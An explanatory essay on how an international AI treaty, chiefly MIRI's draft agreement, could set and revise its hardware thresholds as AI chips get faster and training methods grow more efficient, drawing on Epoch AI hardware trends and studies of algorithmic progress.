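# How an AI treaty could revise its hardware thresholds as chips and algorithms improve

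## What does a hardware threshold in an AI treaty do?

A hardware threshold in an AI treaty is the amount of computing hardware in one place above which the treaty's duties apply. A government with a larger collection on its territory would have to declare it, move it into a monitored facility and admit inspectors. Smaller collections could stay where they are. These rules are meant to stop anyone from secretly training a very powerful AI model. Negotiators have to set the threshold as a number, but chips get faster and training needs less computation every year, so a number that suits the year of signing will become less suitable over time.

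No AI treaty with a hardware threshold is in force. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to establish a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, but the announcement contains no limit on hardware. A handful of proposals exist. The most useful here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers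 as best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### Chips, clusters and operations

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust its parameters, billions of numbers inside the model, until its output improves. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The similar term FLOP/s, meaning operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware.

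AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. They are usually compared with the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA. It performs 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to share one job. Developers of the most capable models need clusters of thousands of chips.

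### Why a limit on training needs a limit on hardware

The MIRI draft has two main training thresholds. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. These thresholds are low, given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, also from MIRI, estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars.

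MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, which may be too late. A developer can estimate beforehand how many operations training will take, but an inspector cannot count the operations on a machine that nobody has told them about. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects with a narrow supply chain, in which NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, states the general principle that wherever enough capacity exists to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under control.

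The hardware threshold determines which machines the treaty covers, and the training thresholds limit what people may do with them. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the hardware threshold and bring it into declared facilities. It would then update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of those chips. Owners would keep their property, and a large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into somebody else's building and use it remotely.

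### What counts as a covered cluster

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or of memory. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. Sixteen H100-equivalents equal 15,824 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory at 80 gigabytes a chip. The original text had only the speed threshold. MIRI announced the memory threshold on 9 April 2026 in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*.

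Chips count together if they share a site, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly on a task over a network. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so two neighbours with gaming computers do not form a cluster by accident. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building do form a cluster, but two do not, because they have exactly 16 chips and the rule applies only above 16.

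The draft also expresses speed in a second unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which comes from American export rules. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. (The combined speed of sixteen H100s in TFLOP/s is the same figure, because it is also 989 × 16.) In 8-bit arithmetic the chip does about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP hardly changes.

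NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the calculation, and the ordinary speed is half as high. A negotiator who copied the headline number would double the threshold without noticing. The draft names the exact model because the same sheet covers a second version of the H100 that is about a quarter slower.

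### From hardware to training runs

One formula connects the two kinds of threshold:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then deliver

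16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The banned level is a hundred times higher and would take 731 days, or two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster right at the hardware threshold could therefore break the reporting rule within about a week, and the draft more or less accepts this. It relies instead on the time a banned run would take. A two-year run would be unprecedented, and MIRI says only that it "might be detected".

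Both times depend on the assumed utilisation and number format. At 30% utilisation instead of 50%, they rise to 12 days and 3.3 years. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they are double the original times. The format matters because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, while the hardware limit is based on 16-bit speed. If developers learned to train well in 4-bit arithmetic, on chips that ran it four times as fast as 16-bit, a cluster with the same TPP would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two.

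The formula implies that choosing a hardware threshold also sets how long a cheat must go unnoticed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for hardware above 10^17 FLOP/s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10^18. These thresholds equal roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s, so both proposals are far more permissive than MIRI about hardware. But both also set their training limit at 10^27 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, and taking the speeds at face value, unlicensed hardware would need more than 600 years to reach that limit under the first proposal and about 63 under the second. MIRI's hardware threshold is the lowest of the three, yet a cheat would reach its training limit soonest.

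### Why sixteen

The two-year figure is the reason for setting the threshold no higher than 16 H100s, and the other reasons are for setting it no lower. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware, and a collection of old game consoles would not reach the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the amount to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect some academics even if it did not affect hobbyists.

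Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The coolers for 1,000 resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can detect on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but 16 chips are far too few for a satellite to detect. Those 16 chips draw at most about 11 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of what the 10,000-chip site draws.

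MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, which I think is the weakest point of that threshold. Enforcement near the threshold would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers, and a lower threshold would depend on them even more. Even so, the commentary on the draft mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold, and the draft makes a technical body responsible for reviewing the definition.

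### The unit decides how the limit ages

In 2025, a limit of 16 H100 chips, 15,824 TFLOP/s, 1,280 gigabytes of memory or $500,000 would have allowed an owner about the same amount of hardware. These limits diverge as chips change. A later chip might, for example, be four times as fast as an H100, have twice the memory and cost $50,000, compared with roughly $31,000 for an H100 in 2025. The table shows the most that an owner could then hold without crossing each kind of limit.

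| Limit written as | New chips allowed | Speed in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 16 | 64 | 6 months | $800,000 |
| 15,824 TFLOP/s | 4 | 16 | 2 years | $200,000 |
| 1,280 GB of memory | 8 | 32 | 1 year | $400,000 |
| $500,000 | 10 | 40 | 10 months | $500,000 |

A limit on the number of chips becomes more permissive with each new generation, even if its wording stays the same. A dollar limit exempts people with small budgets but lets them buy more speed over time. Only the speed limit preserves the two years, and it does so by applying to owners once they have spent $200,000 rather than $500,000. The MIRI draft limits both speed and memory, and the rule applies once either limit is exceeded. The imaginary chip would reach the speed limit first, but a chip with the speed of an H100 and twice its memory would reach the memory limit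 first, and the ninth such chip would exceed it.

A hardware threshold can work even though no unit makes it perfect. In *Part III* of a study of chips with built-in verification, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite the American export rule for AI chips, which uses total processing performance (TPP). They write that after officials revised the rule in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. This suggests that the revised definition covered the right chips. They also expect that governments will have to renegotiate any such threshold continually.

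### Two ways for a threshold to go stale

Tightening a hardware threshold means lowering it so that it covers more hardware, and loosening it means raising it. Even if nobody changes the threshold, it can become tighter or looser in effect.

Erosion is the weakening of an unchanged threshold as hardware below it becomes able to train more capable models. Faster chips are enough to erode a limit on chips or dollars. Better training methods erode every kind of limit, because they don't change any measure of the hardware. They improve algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves threefold, a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP takes a third of that, and sixteen H100s can train it in eight months instead of two years. The run also drops below the ban, into the range where inspectors may approve it.

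Unintended coverage is the opposite drift, in which ordinary machines cross an unchanged threshold because chips have become faster. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take between 48 and 160 such PCs to reach the threshold. That margin is comfortable, but it shrinks with each generation of chips. If that margin disappeared, the treaty would impose duties on people it was never meant to regulate, and inspectors would have far more places to visit.

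With a limit on computing speed like MIRI's, better methods can make the permitted 16 H100-equivalents more dangerous in the same year that faster chips make them more common. Lowering the limit addresses the danger but covers more ordinary machines, while raising it exempts those machines but gives up some of the protection.

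## How fast do chips and training methods improve?

By the usual estimates, training methods improve faster than chips. A new AI chip is roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one from the year before, depending on the measure, while the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. The hardware rate is more certain because manufacturers publish the speed of their chips and researchers can estimate sales, whereas nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the threefold rate applies to small training runs.

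### Speed per chip

Most hardware figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with public databases on chips, data centres and AI models. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, speed per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. That rate includes gains from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers. In an analysis limited to 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI found that speed grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

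These averages are a poor guide to any particular year because chips arrive in generations. In Epoch AI's list of 16-bit speeds, NVIDIA's B200, dated March 2024, is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 from 18 months earlier, which is growth of 70% a year. The Blackwell Ultra followed 17 months after the B200 and was only about 14% faster, which is growth of 9% a year.

Gaming cards have improved at a similar average pace. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, from 2022, performs 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes it a third as fast as the H100 and three times as fast as the RTX 2080 Ti from 2018. The gain over the 2080 Ti is 32% a year, a rough guide to how quickly ordinary machines approach a fixed speed limit.

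### What shorter numbers contribute

Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed. Epoch AI found that chips are on average 11× faster in the 16-bit format that AI developers use than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 13× faster with 8-bit integers. Going from 32 to 16 bits should account for only about a factor of two, and most of the rest comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Tensor cores and the new formats together account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since their introduction.

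The speed gains from using fewer bits per number are running out. Common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would roughly double nominal speed one last time.

Developers also take years to adopt a number format after chips support it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced the formats used to train 272 notable models and found that two earlier 16-bit formats were each used in half of new models by about the third year. On that pattern, 8-bit training would become standard by around 2028. Four-bit training may follow, but it was still hard to keep stable in 2025. The leading companies may be further along, because the sample favours models with published training details and frontier developers publish few. Epoch AI says elsewhere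 that major AI laboratories already train widely in 8-bit formats.

A careless choice of number format can reverse the ranking of two chips. The Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. On 8-bit integers, however, it performs 160 trillion operations per second, against the H100's 2,000 trillion, so a treaty that measured speed in that format would rate the newer chip about a twelfth as fast as the older one. Even specialists make mistakes with these figures. Epoch AI describes the H100 as 59 times faster on 8-bit integers than in 32-bit arithmetic, but the speeds in its own table give a ratio of 30. The sparsity shortcut, which doubles the advertised speed, is the most likely explanation.

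### Memory and price

Chip memory grows more slowly than chip speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory per chip grew 19% a year, doubling about every four years, across chips from 2010 to 2023. If a treaty limits both speed and memory, as the MIRI draft does, the two limits will therefore become outdated at different rates.

Epoch AI measured performance per dollar for the 24 types of AI chip for which it had both sales and price data. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined Total Processing Performance of the chips sold by what buyers had paid, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 49% a year. This measure excludes speed gained only by using fewer bits per number.

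The 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 4.7 times as much performance at the low end and 12.6 times as much at the high end. The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty about three past years, during which growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

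Epoch AI's calculation uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips don't reach in real work. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that advanced chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, offer about 70% of Blackwell's training performance per dollar, which would make Blackwell about 1.4 times better value. On peak figures, the ratio between the GB200, a Blackwell chip, and the H100 is closer to 1.8. The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that a rule based on specification sheets could overstate how much a new generation adds.

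### More chips is different from faster chips

The largest hardware growth figures describe all the world's chips together. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated faster growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, but that figure covered total capacity instead of quarterly sales and included the surge of 2023.

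Much of this growth comes from making more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset covering 10–20% of the world's capacity, found that the number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6× a year and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6×. Together these double the system's performance about every nine months. Both causes also contributed in a single quarter of 2026, when Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number and by 100% in computing power, according to Epoch AI.

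The growth in numbers does not make a cluster just below the treaty's limit any more powerful. It does add to the places where inspectors must look. Anyone who used the 2.5× figure to forecast the speed of a single chip would go badly wrong within a few years:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 1.19× | 2.4× |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit numbers only | 1.36× | 4.7× |
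| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7.3× |
| Speed per chip, shorter formats included | 1.6× | 10× |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× | 98× |

Epoch AI states its totals in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed, whereas the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed. The two methods agree for most chips. Google's TPU v4 is an exception because it runs both formats at the same speed, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.14 in 8-bit. Neither unit measures everything that makes a chip useful. Epoch AI found in the same *Data Insights* series that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

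### The threefold estimate for training methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by estimating how much of the improvement in models over some period the extra computation alone would have produced, then crediting better methods with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

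The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, amount of training data and date. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3× to 1.8×.

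An earlier study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found slower progress in image recognition. As methods improved, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Progress in training methods is measured as what remains after accounting for bigger computers, so it includes any error in the rest of the calculation. Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the total measured progress by a factor of ten. Over eleven years, that would lower the annual rate to about 2×.

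### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the total gain of 22,000× that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without certain inventions and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved 7.9×. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7×, so the savings partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for techniques they had not tested raised the total to 76×, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

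The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The amount of computation this saves depends on the size of the training run, so no single multiplier describes it. In experiments that varied that size, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. At the computing budgets typical of notable models in 2017, the figure was about 77 times.

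Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide a training budget between model size and the amount of data, also has this property. At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352× from the early transformer, 3.7× from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× from everything else. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Ho's total of 22,000× over the same eleven years comes to 2.5× a year, so the two studies are closer on the average pace for large runs than their totals suggest, and they disagree mainly about small runs.

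Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect and judged it negligible, because letting the benefit of extra model size and data change over time did little to improve their formula's fit. But a formula designed to detect gradual change could easily miss a single break around 2017, which is mostly what Gundlach and colleagues report. In their experiments, extra computation benefited a modern transformer and one without most post-2017 improvements almost equally.

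The experiments also have a serious weakness. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extends a curve that starts at 10^16 FLOP to a budget about a million times larger. A small error in the slope would considerably change the 352× figure. The LSTM may also look worse than it is, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data quality and cover no inventions after 2023.

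### What counts as small

At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have cut the compute needed for training by only 20× over about a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to hardware in ten years of Moore's law. But sixteen H100s can perform 10^16 FLOP in less than one second. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, the same cluster would take nine and a half days to reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the transformer's advantage was 352×. Owners of clusters near the treaty's limit can therefore already get almost all of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

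How much compute a training method saves can depend on the size of the run, and this matters more for future methods than for existing ones. Developers now test and tune methods for very large runs, such as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft bans training at 10^24 FLOP, a level 500 times lower. Methods that save compute on the largest runs might save little at 10^24 FLOP and nothing at 10^22.

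*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the extreme case in a short formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 50 adds nothing, because the developer lacks the computation to exploit the better algorithms. If T is 1,000, the same step from 10 to 50 multiplies capability by five. If this formula held, a limit on computation would also cap how much a cheater could gain from new research, although the real relationship is surely less abrupt.

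A treaty may not be able to rely on this effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself raises the possibility that researchers found methods that favour large runs because their employers were preparing for large runs. If a treaty banned those runs, anyone still working on algorithms would have a strong reason to look for savings at small scale, and the slow progress of the past would be a poor guide to what they might find. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the best inventions look unremarkable in small experiments, so people without large computers might overlook them.

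### Catching up is easier than leading

An estimate of algorithmic efficiency can measure two quite different things. One is how much less computation a developer needs to match an existing model. The other is how much the leading developers benefit from better methods when they build something nobody has built before.

A developer behind the frontier can copy published methods, avoid approaches that have already failed, and train on text written by stronger models, while the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. A later model may also match an earlier one on well-known tests but not in other respects, so its scores can overstate its ability. For these reasons, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability can fall sharply while the frontier advances at a steadier pace.

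Recent evidence suggests that catching up to a given level of performance has become very fast. MIRI used the threefold estimate to choose its training thresholds, but says the trend appears to be much faster in more recent data, without giving a number. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level chosen. This figure is unsuitable for a formula that sets training thresholds, because it measures the price of using models rather than training them and partly reflects cheaper chips. Still, the hundredfold spread shows that the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the milestone chosen.

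The usual measure of efficiency hardly works for the effort of reaching an ability for the first time. Hernandez and Brown observe that before a task becomes feasible, older methods would have needed an astronomical amount of computation, so the saving from the first methods that succeed is equally large. They suspect that efficiency often improves faster before an ability first appears than afterwards, and that their 44× figure therefore strongly understates progress.

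The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with one modern refinement, a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year, because larger models gain more from the transformer design. But the same models are always twice as efficient as a standard transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

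The catch-up rate matters for a treaty if the danger is a known model that others might reproduce. No measured rate applies directly to superintelligence, which nobody has built. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after it was drafted. If training methods improve 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run three to nine times larger at the time of drafting.

### Sudden jumps

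The evidence suggests that the average of 3× a year reflects a few large leaps rather than steady progress. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for 72% of all progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Long periods of small refinements separated the leaps.

Estimates of how much the transformer improved training efficiency vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2× gain, equal to almost two years of progress at their average rate, although Gundlach and colleagues cite them for 60×. Another estimate is 20–50× for runs of about 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues obtain 77× for typical notable models of 2017, which would equal about four years of average progress. Some of this variation would be expected if the gain depends on the size of the run, since the studies compare runs of different sizes.

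Better training methods can also spread faster than better chips. Faster chips have to be manufactured and bought, so they take years to affect the world's clusters. A published method can reach every existing cluster, including undeclared ones, as soon as someone writes the software.

### Improvement after the main training run

Estimates of training efficiency mostly leave out some of the ways models improve. After the main training run, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error. They can also let it compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, combine both techniques. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the step from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computation for the main run. Part of this gain comes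 from using more computation for each answer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability broadly by combining scores from many tests. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. More computation also contributed, because the training runs of leading language models have grown 5× a year since 2020. The index therefore doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better methods.

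These gains weaken the link between the size of a training run and the abilities of the finished system. A model trained within the legal limit could later become more capable through post-training or longer computation, on hardware that also stays within the limit.

### AI systems that do AI research

The historical rates all date from a time when people did nearly all the research, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents for programming, valued at list prices, had recently doubled about every month.

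Both figures measure work that goes into research, and progress need not grow in proportion to it. Agents may take over routine tasks first, and researchers may spend more on them simply because they have become useful for longer jobs. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose in a straight line from late 2024 to November 2026, with no clear acceleration. But the index measures finished models, which lag behind research, so it might not show a recent change yet.

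How much automated research can speed up algorithmic progress depends partly on whether new algorithms help only in large training runs. If they do, even a sudden improvement in the algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had accumulated enough computing power to use them. If automated researchers can instead find methods that work well on sixteen chips, efficiency at the treaty's limit could improve much faster than any of the historical estimates, and an inspector would see no change in the hardware.

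## Should the threshold go down or up over time?

Better training methods are a reason to lower the hardware threshold and faster chips are a reason to raise it, but the first takes effect much sooner. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. At the usual rates of improvement, a limit that kept pace with training methods would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years, whereas a gaming card would take about 14 years to reach 16 H100-equivalents.

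### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Suppose the parties to a treaty want an undeclared cluster to stay as weak as it was at signing, so that training a model of a given ability on it always takes the same time. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the model needs 1/a as much computation after one year and 1/a^t as much after t years. The largest permitted cluster has to shrink at the same rate:

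N(t) = 16 / a^t

At a = 3, the threshold N falls from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. It drops below one after ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years. The table also includes a slow and a fast rate, which are the two ends of the 95% confidence interval that Ho and colleagues found for language models.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below one H100 after |
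|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 years |
| 3× | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 5.3× | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 years |

Even at the slow rate, the threshold reaches a single chip within five years. The commentary on the MIRI draft mentions lowering it from 16 chips to 8, which would offset less than eight months of progress at 3× a year.

If the threshold stays at 16 H100s instead, there is less time to catch a cheat as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 16 H100s two years to train when the treaty is signed would take the same chips 81 days two years later, and 27 days after three years.

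As a separate safeguard, the draft limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP at declared facilities to techniques on an approved list, so a new method can't legally be used in these runs until the treaty's technical body adds it. This safeguard doesn't work on undeclared clusters, because nobody checks the code they run.

### When ordinary machines reach a fixed limit

If the threshold stays at 16 H100-equivalents, faster chips will eventually bring hardware under the treaty that it wasn't meant to cover. The fastest AI chips gain about 36% a year in 16-bit speed, the measure used in the draft. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, equals 2.5 H100s. At that rate, a single chip would pass 16 about six years later, around 2031. The 1.6× annual rate would bring that forward to 2029, but it includes gains from shorter number formats, which a 16-bit limit doesn't count.

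A single server can already exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A server with eight H100s reaches half the limit, while one with eight B200s comes to 17.6 H100-equivalents and one with eight Blackwell Ultras comes to 20. A laboratory that replaced its only eight-H100 server with either newer model would go from having no duties to being subject to declaration and inspection, with the same number of chips.

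Personal computers would take much longer to reach the limit. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed would have to become 48 times as fast to reach it alone, which would take 14 years at 32% growth a year. A workstation with four such cards would take nine years. Both estimates depend on a growth rate measured between just two cards, so they could easily be wrong by several years. The draft's memory limit would take longer still to affect single devices, because at 19% growth a year, chip memory would need 16 years to go from the H100's 80 gigabytes to 1,280.

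These dates hold only if the threshold stays fixed. If it falls threefold each year to keep pace with training methods, while gaming cards improve by 32% a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of four annually and a single card exceeds the threshold after 2.8 years instead of 14. The treaty would then cover ordinary gaming computers within three years.

### The purpose of the threshold decides its direction

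The formula N(t) assumes that the treaty exists to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach. For MIRI, that level is superintelligence, and it sets its limits below today's best models only as a precaution, because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous. MIRI also describes a stricter aim, which might appeal to people worried about job losses, of preventing anyone from ever training a model better than those that already exist. That aim requires a lower starting threshold but the same rate of tightening, because the ability of existing models is also a fixed level.

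A treaty could instead use its threshold to keep small developers a set distance behind the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better training methods. Under the "access effect", a given ability needs less computation, so more people can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given amount of computation produces a better model, so those with the most hardware move further ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for methods that need less training data.

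In Pilz, Heim and Brown's example, the developer with the most computing power is the first to reach some dangerous ability. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, after further efficiency gains, and by then the leader has something considerably better. If new methods help everyone equally, the gap between the two depends only on their hardware. The training runs of leading language models have grown about 5× a year since 2020. At that pace, a treaty based only on this gap could raise its hardware threshold fivefold every year.

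A constant gap between leaders and followers is useful only if somebody uses the lead to prepare for what the followers will be able to do. Scher and colleagues doubt that preparation would be enough. They expect AI to make at least some forms of attack, possibly with biological weapons, too hard to defend against, and they think attackers may get new tools before defenders have secured their systems. The argument for loosening also does not apply under their draft, because a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP stops the leaders from pulling ahead, while the access effect would continue as long as methods improved.

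A third possible purpose is to cover whatever people might otherwise hide. Inspectors look for buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment, but can't tell from these how fast the chips inside are. Suppose the smallest site they can find has about 100 chips. Such a site would have held 100 H100-equivalents in 2022, but would hold 465 after five years of 36% annual growth in chip speed. A threshold that tracked what inspectors can find would have to rise with chip speed, while N(t) falls to 0.07 over the same five years. No number can satisfy both, and faster chips and better methods each widen the gap.

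### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

If a treaty only lowered its threshold, it would eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues argue from the same threefold rate that inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until monitoring data centres was no longer enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather stop the efficiency gains so that the threshold can stay roughly where it is.

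Sudden inventions strengthen their case. If progress were a steady 3× a year, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. But by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which would have cut N from 16 to 2.2 at once. By Gundlach's estimate of 77×, N would have fallen to 0.2, less than one gaming card. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI outside today's deep learning, which might need far less computation from the start. They cite the fact that people learn from far less data than AI models do as evidence that much better methods exist.

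The draft would restrict research on training methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI, and on ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or "controlled", which means allowed if monitored. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

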